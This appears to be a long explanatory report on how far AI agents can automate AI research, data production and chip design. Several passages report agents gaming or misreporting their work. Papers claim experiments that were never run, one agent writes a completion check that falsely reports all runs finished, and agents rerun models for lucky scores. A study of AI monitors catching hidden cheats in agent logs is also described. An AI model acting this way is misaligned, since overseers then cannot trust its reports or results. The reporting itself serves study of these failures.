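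Choosing a next step is a small decision. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested longer chains of such decisions by giving agents the central question of a finished but unpublished paper. The agent could not look up the answer, and that paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The study used two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a table of new data differs from the data a model normally handles.

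Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections. The engineering went well, though most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

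The agents went wrong when the first results came in. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of the first looked promising. Within 14 hours, the data agent tried and rejected six approaches, using small tests with artificial changes to the data. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector was available. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

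A second AI reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. It never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It made most of the same mistakes, but it did find a real dataset to test on.

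Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had their own favoured approach. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed the data agent towards its negative conclusion. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the graders objected to basic choices of data and reasoning, and more money probably would not have fixed those problems, since the agents left money in their budgets unspent.

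Choosing a good question is apparently only part of the difficulty, because agents also fail when a scientist chooses the question for them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished follow-up ideas from ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, along with the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. The agents knew these conditions from the start and had no time limit. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed a check of honesty and traceability, and 68 claimed work that the agents had not completed.

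Under the strict grading, missing one item out of many was enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 84% of the items about the research itself, though it also did the grading. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found lax self-checking in 58. In one of those 58, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then wrote a completion check based on the schedule rather than the plan, and the check reported that all 41 runs were finished.

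### Building tests with and without human guidance

Developers keep needing new benchmarks because models improve until the old ones are too easy. Building one means deciding what is worth measuring, and there is no formula for that. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other research agents and varied how much people helped it. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks, had models attempt them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds to make them harder. Five AI judges checked that each version was still valid and solvable, because the agent could otherwise make a task harder by making it impossible.

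With no guidance, the agent chose its own subject and built a benchmark. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process, scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark is nearly useless for telling strong models apart. In another run, a person asked in one sentence for a test of whether a model can tell if a reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the result. When a person wrote a detailed specification and picked the source material, it scored 66. On a benchmark about avoiding dead-end research ideas, the same change from a sentence to a specification lowered its score only from 91 to 84.

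Advice also helped when it was given partway through a run. A run on bugs that silently spoil a model's training had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92 after five rounds. The researchers let one copy of the run continue alone and gave the other copy three instructions: set jobs that take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64 with the advice and to 88 without it.

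The figures come from single runs, and a harder test is not necessarily a better one. The detailed specification also included both advice and hand-picked sources, so the study cannot show how much of the value came from the person's judgement and how much from the sources. But the results suggest that a person who only states a goal contributes little, and that much of the useful judgement lies in working out what the goal requires.

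### Picking the experiment worth running

*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to the same weakness on a much larger scale. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, and checked how well the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026. For comparison, they measured how well the human papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level on the literature they cited and 18% on their ideas. They often shared a problem or a motivation with a human paper, but seldom the concrete approach or the research plan.

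Similarity to other people's work is an odd measure of taste, because an original idea would match nothing. The researchers therefore had experts rate proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so they were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. At least four of the six models were light, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better.

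Kanke tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposals. AI auditors rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but not detectably more often than the experiments the agents had written down first.

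These agents could produce plenty of worthwhile experiments but were poor at telling which was best. The same may be true of judging other people's ideas. Kanke cites earlier work in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

### Review as a bottleneck

When experiments take little effort to run, they produce results faster than people can check them. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, and that staff working with Claude come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Claude now also reviews each proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

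Research results are harder to check than code, because a good score may depend on a cheat somewhere in a very long record of an agent's work. Li and colleagues tested how well AI monitors could find such cheats in 169 records. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The researchers had inserted the cheats themselves in most of the records, so that they knew the right answer. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

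People can check agents' work more easily if they make the agents document it. Chen and colleagues required a short paper on each method before the agent saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A second model compared the paper with the code. A monitor later confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score by luck. For now, Wen and colleagues spend much less time understanding the agents' ideas than they would need to come up with those ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but nobody can understand.

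### A lasting advantage or one more skill

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a member of the team behind the two case studies, thinks people will keep this part of the work for a long time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified, and that creativity and judgement are hard even to test. He expects that as AI takes over building systems, people will move to evaluating them and deciding where the field should go, much as sailors went from rowing ships to steering them.

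This fits how developers train models, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and no program can currently determine whether a question deserves a year of work. The available substitutes are poor. According to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), one earlier group used how quickly papers gather citations, which rewards fashionable topics as well as good ones.

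Anthropic thinks it possible that taste is another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Several of the results above show progress. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 on the next-step comparison. In Kanke's study, about three in five of the larger four models' experiments were good on average, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. Honesty in the follow-up papers also improved. Claude Opus 5 passed that check on none of its 15 papers and Opus 5.5 passed on four, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. These results don't show that models will catch up with good researchers, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

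Human judgement is also easier to match than it may seem. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. In the weak-to-strong project, agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

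Wen and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from that project, that research may need only diversity and not taste. If an experiment costs a few dollars, an agent can try every reasonable idea and keep what works. Anthropic similarly argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with few great insights. This is plausible for small models. But a company cannot do a hundred full-size training runs to find the best one, and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that success with small models may not carry over. Judgement is most valuable when experiments are expensive, as they are for some of the biggest decisions about a successor model.

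Developers may be able to train research taste directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters that learn from past public leaderboard results to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. This turns one part of taste into a task with a checkable answer, but only for ideas that a benchmark can compare. AI reviewers could provide a broader signal. In the two case studies, the agents' built-in AI reviewer correctly rejected every draft, while an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early ones. Since neither project produced a good paper, nobody knows whether the built-in reviewer would have recognised one. Research agents also leave a record of every failed idea and abandoned setting, which human scientists rarely publish, and Wen and colleagues propose using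 these logs to train the next agents.

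## Producing and checking training data

Most of the agents described so far started with data that people had already gathered and cleaned. Building a successor also means producing that data, from collecting raw text to checking the finished set. Software now carries out almost every step, but people decide which steps to use, supply knowledge that isn't on the web, and approve the result.

### From web pages to a training mix

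Collecting data needs the least human labour. Programs called crawlers follow links and save billions of pages, while people negotiate licences for books and news archives and decide which sites to leave out.

The same article may appear on hundreds of websites, and a model that trains on hundreds of copies tends to memorise it. Software therefore computes a short code, or hash, from each document and deletes documents whose codes match. To find near-copies, it splits documents into short runs of words and measures how many runs two documents share. Engineers choose how much overlap counts as a copy. If they set the threshold too low, the software also deletes different contracts that share standard clauses.

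Filtering removes spam, garbled text and pages of little use. Simple rules catch some of these, such as pages made up mostly of symbols. For the rest, developers use model-based filtering, in which people or a large language model grade a sample of pages and a small model learns to predict the grades. Engineers then run the small model over the whole collection and keep the pages it scores highest. The small model learns to favor whatever the graders graded highly, which may not be what makes data useful for training.

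A good filter can make a smaller dataset better than a larger one. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on pictures with captions. Training on the full collection gave an average score of 0.134 across 38 tests. Keeping only the 30% of pairs that an existing model rated as the best matches between caption and picture raised the score to 0.147. Keeping the 30% whose wording most resembled the target tasks lowered it to 0.108.

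Finally, engineers choose how much of the training data should be code, mathematics, ordinary web text and so on. They usually compare mixes on small models first. Software can search through the proportions, but someone has to decide which abilities matter most. Kang and colleagues consider this the general pattern in data work. Tools exist for each operation, but people still make most of the decisions about which to use, how to adapt them, and when to change course after noisy test results.

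### Agents that choose the data

Kang and colleagues also tested whether agents could take over those decisions. An agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 for training a model that answers questions about images. The training method was fixed, and the agent had ten rounds to revise its choice. The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. A random 10,000 examples brought it to 31.9, and two published selection methods brought it to 33.2 and 33.3. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7, achieving 59% of the gain from the whole pool with 1.5% of the data.

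The agents seldom crashed, but they explored little. After finding an approach that worked, they mostly adjusted the proportions of different data sources. Giving them a list of other strategies did not raise their best score. The highest score, 34.9, came when the harness forced the agent to adapt a published method in every round. The agent ended up choosing the examples that a model predicted worst, except for the very worst, which were probably garbled. But sessions under this rule averaged only 34.0, and requiring the agent to cite evidence for each change lowered the average to 32.9.

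AI companies need models that are good at many things, which makes training data harder to choose. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents search Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, for data in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming. Each agent trained a model for five rounds and saw its scores after each round. On separate test questions, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, improved the models by an average of 2.3 points. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol improved them by 0.6 points, and a third agent made them slightly worse.

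In all nine combinations of three agents and three base models, the final model scored lower in mathematics than it had before the agent started, a loss the averages hide. In seven of the nine, the best round came before the last. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) also found unsteady progress, and its agents often failed to use test results to improve their data strategy. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the best version, but an agent whose results get worse with more feedback is not yet running the process well.

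Agents have done better when they could change more than the data. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra revised the data, the training program and the harness of a software agent. The agent then solved 53.7% of real programming problems, up from 32.9% and close to the 55.4% solved by a version that people had developed. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the data.

### Labels and expert examples

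Some training data must be labelled with a judgement, such as which of two replies is better. AI models now do much of this labelling. People write the instructions, check samples and settle the difficult cases.

The human work has become more specialised. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains why. No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed marking criteria that a model can use to grade other models' answers.

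The article follows Katya, a writer who lost work to AI and took a job with the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a long list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers paused the project two days after Katya started and soon cancelled it. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

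*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information found in a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million in those six months.

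Mercor's revenue from model developers is still small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all model developers together was about 6% of that. But Mercor has several large competitors, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts the industry's spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. AI companies also produce data themselves, and the article cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their computing.

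In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim because Mercor sells expert data, but investors seem to agree with it. The same post announces $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion.

### Synthetic data with a checker

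A model can write training examples far more cheaply than an expert can, but it is hard to make sure the examples are better than what the model would normally produce. If they are not, the next model has little to learn from them.

A model that usually gets problems wrong can still produce correct training data if a program checks its answers. Suppose a model writes 100,000 problems such as "Which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051?" and tries to solve each one, succeeding 30% of the time. A checking program multiplies the proposed numbers. It keeps 83 and 97, which give 8,051, and rejects 81 and 99, which give 8,019. The next model trains on the about 30,000 problems that were solved correctly.

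This works because checking is easier than solving. Finding the two numbers may take dozens of trial divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information the model did not reliably have. Developers can also check code by running tests, and proofs by using a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. For other problems, some developers keep the answer the model gives most often, but this fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, which the next model may then learn.

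Small errors in the checker matter most on hard problems. Suppose it accepts all right answers but also 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves 30% of the problems, about 96% of the accepted answers are right. If it solves only 1%, accepted wrong answers outnumber right ones by about two to one. A checker that is adequate for today's problems may therefore be too inaccurate for the harder ones used to train a successor.

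Some subjects have no exact answers. For these, *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) replaced the checking program with a comparison between two models. An agent read computer science papers and wrote questions about them, each with marking criteria. It kept a question only if a large model's average score was at least 0.65 and a small model's was below 0.5, with a gap of at least 0.2. The agent's first attempts were usually too easy, and an accepted question took 6.6 attempts on average. More than 10,000 papers yielded 1,300 usable questions after a final quality check.

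The small model then trained on these questions, and its score on new ones of the same kind rose from 0.366 to 0.632. Training on the same number of questions from a single prompt raised it only to 0.500. With legal documents, the single prompt produced questions that were too hard, and the agent made them easier. The method clearly helps adjust difficulty. But the same model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the computer science questions, graded the answers during training and marked the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers that Kimi scores highly. The questions also drew on papers that people had written, so the process still depended on human knowledge.

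### How training on model output can make a model worse

If nothing outside a model selects which of its outputs the next model trains on, the next model inherits the first one's mistakes and loses some of its variety. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 training documents, and a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data generates 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover it. Over many generations, rare facts and unusual styles disappear and common ones take up more of the data.

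Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text, an effect often called model collapse. The decline was much smaller when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mix. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models could avoid collapse if each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Developers normally keep their human-written data, so they can avoid this kind of collapse. But Tom Davidson notes in the Forethought essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mix that includes some human data.

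Selection doesn't help if the selector makes systematic mistakes. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in the training of research agents, where running the agents' experiments costs more than generating their code. They had a language model predict each experiment's score instead of running it. The predicted score is the true score plus a bias, which persists however many predictions one averages, and random noise. They showed that after *T* steps of training, the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable score is at most

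ε(*T*) + O(*B*²) + O(σ²)

Here, *B* is the largest bias and σ measures the noise. The first term shrinks as training continues, and smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise, but neither reduces the bias term. The researchers dealt with the bias by running about 10% of the groups of experiments for real and using the results to correct the predictions. Training was three to four times faster than when every experiment was run for real, and the agents did at least as well.

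Training on model output makes a successor worse when that output replaces human data, when nothing independent checks it, or when the checker keeps making the same error. Companies can avoid all three problems in mathematics and programming, but an unbiased check is much harder to find for a legal opinion or a research plan.

### Building training environments

A training environment combines a place to act, a task and an automatic score. For a programming agent, it might be a copy of some software with a bug, a description of the problem and tests that pass only after the bug is properly fixed. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that progress in training agents now depends more on the supply of environments than on the learning algorithm.

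People still build many training environments by hand. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct one weakness in a leading model. *SPADE* (2026) mentions an earlier project in which researchers built 400 environments by hand.

Agents can now do much of this work for programming tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which one agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem description. In a different system, agents deliberately break working software to create repair tasks with known solutions. AutoGym determines the valid solutions and the checks before it builds the task, so the right answer is also known in advance.

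Producing an environment can take very little computation. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), each of four methods produced 100 verified environments using between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or less than 30,000 per environment. This isn't directly comparable to a week of an engineer's time, because these methods vary tasks that already have reliable tests, while Mechanize's engineers start from a newly discovered weakness.

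An environment also has to be the right difficulty. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times and gives each attempt an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average. The model learns to do more of what earned a positive advantage. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With pass-or-fail scoring, scores vary most when about half the attempts succeed. A fixed collection of environments therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. SPADE trains a second model to design the environments, so that the tasks get harder as the first model gets better.

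*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic task construction to AI research. The researchers' software searched conference papers and an existing collection of tests to find datasets that could serve as targets for post-training. Agents found 547 candidates and got 315 to run. The researchers then removed tasks with unstable scores and tasks on which a strong model didn't beat a weak one by at least ten points, which left 281.

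They had frontier models work on these tasks, deleted sessions that involved cheating or produced no improvement, and trained smaller models on the remaining 324 sessions. The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4. This is a real step towards AI systems teaching other systems to build AI, but people had written the papers, collected the datasets and designed the original tests. The software converted their work into tasks for agents to practise on.

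### Auditing

Auditors check training data for private information, wrong labels, biased selection and questions from the tests that will later measure the model. Software compares the data with those tests. Kang and colleagues' harness, for example, rejected any dataset that contained a test question or a long passage from one. This kind of check can miss reworded questions. The researchers warn that agents may remove examples of rare groups or situations because this can raise the average score. They recommend that people or separate programs review what agents select.

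AI reviewers can find subtler problems. In the benchmark-building experiment by Li and colleagues, the reviewers noticed that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. They also found that the agent had cited a chapter of a statistics textbook, but the file it had saved was identical to the home page of a university department. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the agent, so they may well have missed errors that this model tends to make. People still decide what an audit should look for and whether a flawed dataset is good enough to use.

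### Will data slow automated research?

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks more efficient learning will remove most of the need for data. Current models learn from far more examples than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed vastly more data. Once AI systems can do AI research, Davidson expects them to find an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as a person. They could develop it on digital tasks and then apply it to others, because learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks. The algorithm behind the program AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

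With such an algorithm, companies would need relatively little data for each new job. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. He allows for some delays, because data becomes harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce, and because new techniques lack the millions of tutorials and code examples from which models learned the old ones. He has not calculated the effect of these problems, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the rapid phase of AI progress.

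Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, replies that the data for most skills does not exist. The web is full of advice about negotiation, for example, but has few step-by-step records of people negotiating. More efficient learning cannot help without data to learn from. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because someone has to know what success looks like to score them. He notes that even in programming, where scoring is relatively easy, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

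Reed's essay is mainly about whether AI would quickly master everything else once AI research has been automated. But Reed told Transformer that missing data would also slow the automation of AI research itself. Designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters depend on experience people have not written down, as does work in chip factories. Some of the necessary knowledge would have to come from studies nobody has done yet.

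Davidson and Reed disagree less about training data than their conclusions suggest. Davidson's argument for efficient learning starts with AI that can already do research, and Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay reaching that stage. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research judgement. If training on some tasks does little to improve performance on others, companies might have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process.

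Davidson's argument is stronger for AI research than for most other work, because the companies that need the data also employ the people who could produce it. They can record every experiment, code change and discussion. These records should contain plenty of examples of debugging but very few of choosing the design for a full-scale training run. Companies rarely make that choice, and its consequences may take months to appear.

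Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of experts limits the work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Building the tasks requires people who are exceptionally good at inventing attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that working too quickly would "just produce slop". A supplier has reason to emphasise how scarce its experts are, but his claim is consistent with the point above that automatic methods work best when someone has already built a reliable test.

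The best evidence would come from measuring how much training on one research skill improves others. A company could train a model on debugging and tuning, leave out every task that involves choosing experiments, and then test whether the model had become better at choosing them. It could repeat this with each new generation and record how many expert hours and environments each additional skill required. If those numbers fell sharply, Davidson would probably be right that data is a temporary problem, but Reed's view would look much stronger if every skill still needed its own large collection of data.

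Published results are more limited. Gao and colleagues found that practising post-training on some tasks makes a model better at post-training on others, which is transfer within one kind of work. Mercor's growth is also inconclusive, since companies may be buying more expert data because models generalise poorly or because they are expanding into more professions.

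## Designing, making and running AI hardware

Until tape-out, a chip exists only as files, and software can check most of the work engineers do on them. After that, people and machines have to make, test, install and repair physical objects, with long waits between steps. AI agents have advanced quickly in design but have done much less in the physical work.

### From specification to repair

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the work up to volume production into 13 stages. The table groups these into eight steps and adds the work in the data centre.

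| Step | What happens | Automatic check | Physical work or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Architects decide what the chip is for and divide it into blocks | Partial: simulations estimate speed, power and area | None |
| Hardware description code | Engineers specify what each block does at every clock tick | Yes | None |
| Verification | Tests and proofs compare the code with the specification | Yes, for the cases someone thought to test | None, but weeks of computing |
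| Placement and routing | Software turns the code into logic gates, positions them and draws the wires | Yes | None |
| Tape-out | The company sends the final file to the factory | Yes, against thousands of manufacturing rules | None |
| Fabrication | The factory builds up the circuits on silicon wafers | Measurements along the way | Two to four months |
| Packaging | A factory encloses the chips and connects them to memory | Electrical tests | Factory work |
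| First power-on and debugging | Engineers run the first chips and look for faults | Partial | Laboratory work, often followed by another fabrication run |
| Installation | Technicians mount, cable and cool the machines | Software tests the connections | Manual work, after waiting for a building and power |
| Repair | Technicians replace failed parts | Software detects many faults | Manual work |

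Hardware description code describes circuit parts that all operate at once, whereas an ordinary program runs line by line. At each clock tick, small memories called registers take in new values, and the signals between them have to arrive before the next tick, which at 5 GHz comes 0.2 nanoseconds later. The slowest path therefore limits the speed of the whole chip, and shortening it may mean rewriting the code and verifying it again.

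Verification can take up to 70% of the effort in a chip project. Engineers define which inputs are legal, have software generate millions of them at random, and compare the results with a reference model. For some blocks, they can also prove mathematically that a fault is impossible. About 90% of the planned test cases go quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks because someone has to think of rare combinations, such as a buffer filling up just as another part of the chip interrupts it. Companies rely heavily on their knowledge of past bugs to find these combinations.

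Testing is also slow. Engineers speed it up by running the design on FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can rewire by loading a file. Wong and colleagues put the speed of these systems at about 50 MHz, 1,000 times faster than simulation on ordinary processors. One second of operation on a 1 GHz chip therefore takes 20 seconds to reproduce on FPGAs and more than five hours in simulation. As a result, a real chip can reach situations in its first day that no earlier test covered.

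The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and sometimes it doesn't even start up. Engineers attach probes to trace the fault, and can test a repair by using a beam of ions to cut or rejoin tiny wires. They then send the factory a corrected design and wait for new chips.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

Google's AlphaChip works on floorplanning, the part of placement that decides where a block's large components go. These are mostly memories, and engineers call them macros. The system places macros one at a time, and other software positions the much more numerous small gates. When the layout is complete, a neural network receives a reward that is roughly

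reward = −(*W* + λ*C* + γ*D*)

Here, *W* is the estimated length of the wires, *C* measures how crowded the wiring is, and *D* measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much *C* and *D* count. The network learns from many attempts on many blocks, so it should improve with experience.

People worked out what AlphaChip should be rewarded for. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, project leaders Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini say they began with a simple estimate of wire length from academic papers. This annoyed the engineers of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, who cared about the wires as finally routed, and about timing, power and area. One of the engineers then wrote fast approximations of wire crowding that AlphaChip could optimise.

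People also chose the final layouts. Google divides a TPU into dozens of blocks, each with a person or team responsible for it. These owners compared AlphaChip's layout with their own and would take the blame if the one they picked failed. Goldie says they chose AlphaChip's layout only if it was better on every measure, and that AlphaChip supplied more of the chip with each generation. Google has used it in four generations of TPU. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* quotes the chip company MediaTek, which has extended the method for its own designs.

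Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats older methods. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented it and reported in 2023 that human experts and a commercial tool usually did better. They said simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it runs, also did better in many cases. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, argued that Google's original 2021 paper in *Nature* compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives and left out details needed to reproduce it.

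Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's group had not run the method as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training on other blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training before the results levelled off, and tested on older types of chip. *Nature* had by then reviewed the original paper, let it stand and published an addendum.

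The complaint about pre-training is serious because learning from earlier blocks is the main idea behind AlphaChip. But Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024, so outsiders could not easily have tested one. The manufactured TPUs show that AlphaChip's layouts work and that experienced engineers sometimes preferred them, but not how the best rival software would have done with the same amount of computation. To settle that, researchers would need modern chip designs that everyone can test on, and companies keep those secret.

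### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve code through an evolutionary search like AIRA2's. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit planned for a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to Google's technical paper, though, the standard software that turns code into gates independently found the same saving.

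AlphaEvolve did more by improving software for chips that Google already had. It made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. If both figures are right, that kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. People chose these problems and wrote the programs that scored AlphaEvolve's solutions.

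### Agents that design whole processors

Agents have recently moved on to designing whole processors. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025), an engineer still guided the agents, especially when they were debugging or converting code into gates.

A few months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor* a run with no human help between specification and layout. Their company, Verkor, gave its agents a 219-word description of a simple processor that uses the RISC-V instruction set. The agents also had Spike, a program that simulates how such a processor should behave. They wrote a plan, then code and tests for each part, and ran the same programs on their design and on Spike. When the results differed, they searched the recorded signals for the cause. In one case, the processor jumped to another part of the program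 but still carried out the instruction after the jump, so it stored a value in the wrong register.

After 12 hours, the agents had several complete layouts. The best reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the 1.6 GHz in the specification. People wrote that specification and decided when to stop the run. Without the specification's limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, the agents sometimes designed a much slower processor. They also made mistakes that a hardware engineer would be unlikely to make. For example, they reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the chip, until the timing report showed otherwise.

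The processor's layout measures only 70 by 70 micrometres, so about 175,000 copies would fit into the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. By comparison, AMD's MI455X, an AI chip, has 320 billion transistors on 12 separate pieces of silicon. Verkor says its agents have also fixed faults in a much more complex processor without particular trouble. The small processor's layout follows ASAP7, a set of rules that researchers use to imitate a 7-nanometre process. No factory uses those rules, so someone would have to redo the physical design before a factory could make the chip.

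Verkor gave the next version of its system a harder task with a looser description. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), agents turned TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing a language model's working memory, into a circuit. People chose the method, the target FPGA, the clock speed and the number formats, and told the agents to leave out error handling. Over 80 hours, the agents worked out the architecture, wrote and tested the code and produced a layout for the FPGA. They also found that one of their circuits calculated exponentials too inaccurately, and replaced the formula.

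The agents tested the circuit in simulation, using data from a small language model. Limited server capacity restricted the full test to 64 tokens of text, though Verkor would have liked to try 32,000. Another task, adding a feature to an existing network switch, needed several pages of instructions on buffers, counters and the order in which data should leave. Agents seem to need less guidance when they start from scratch than when they work within someone else's design.

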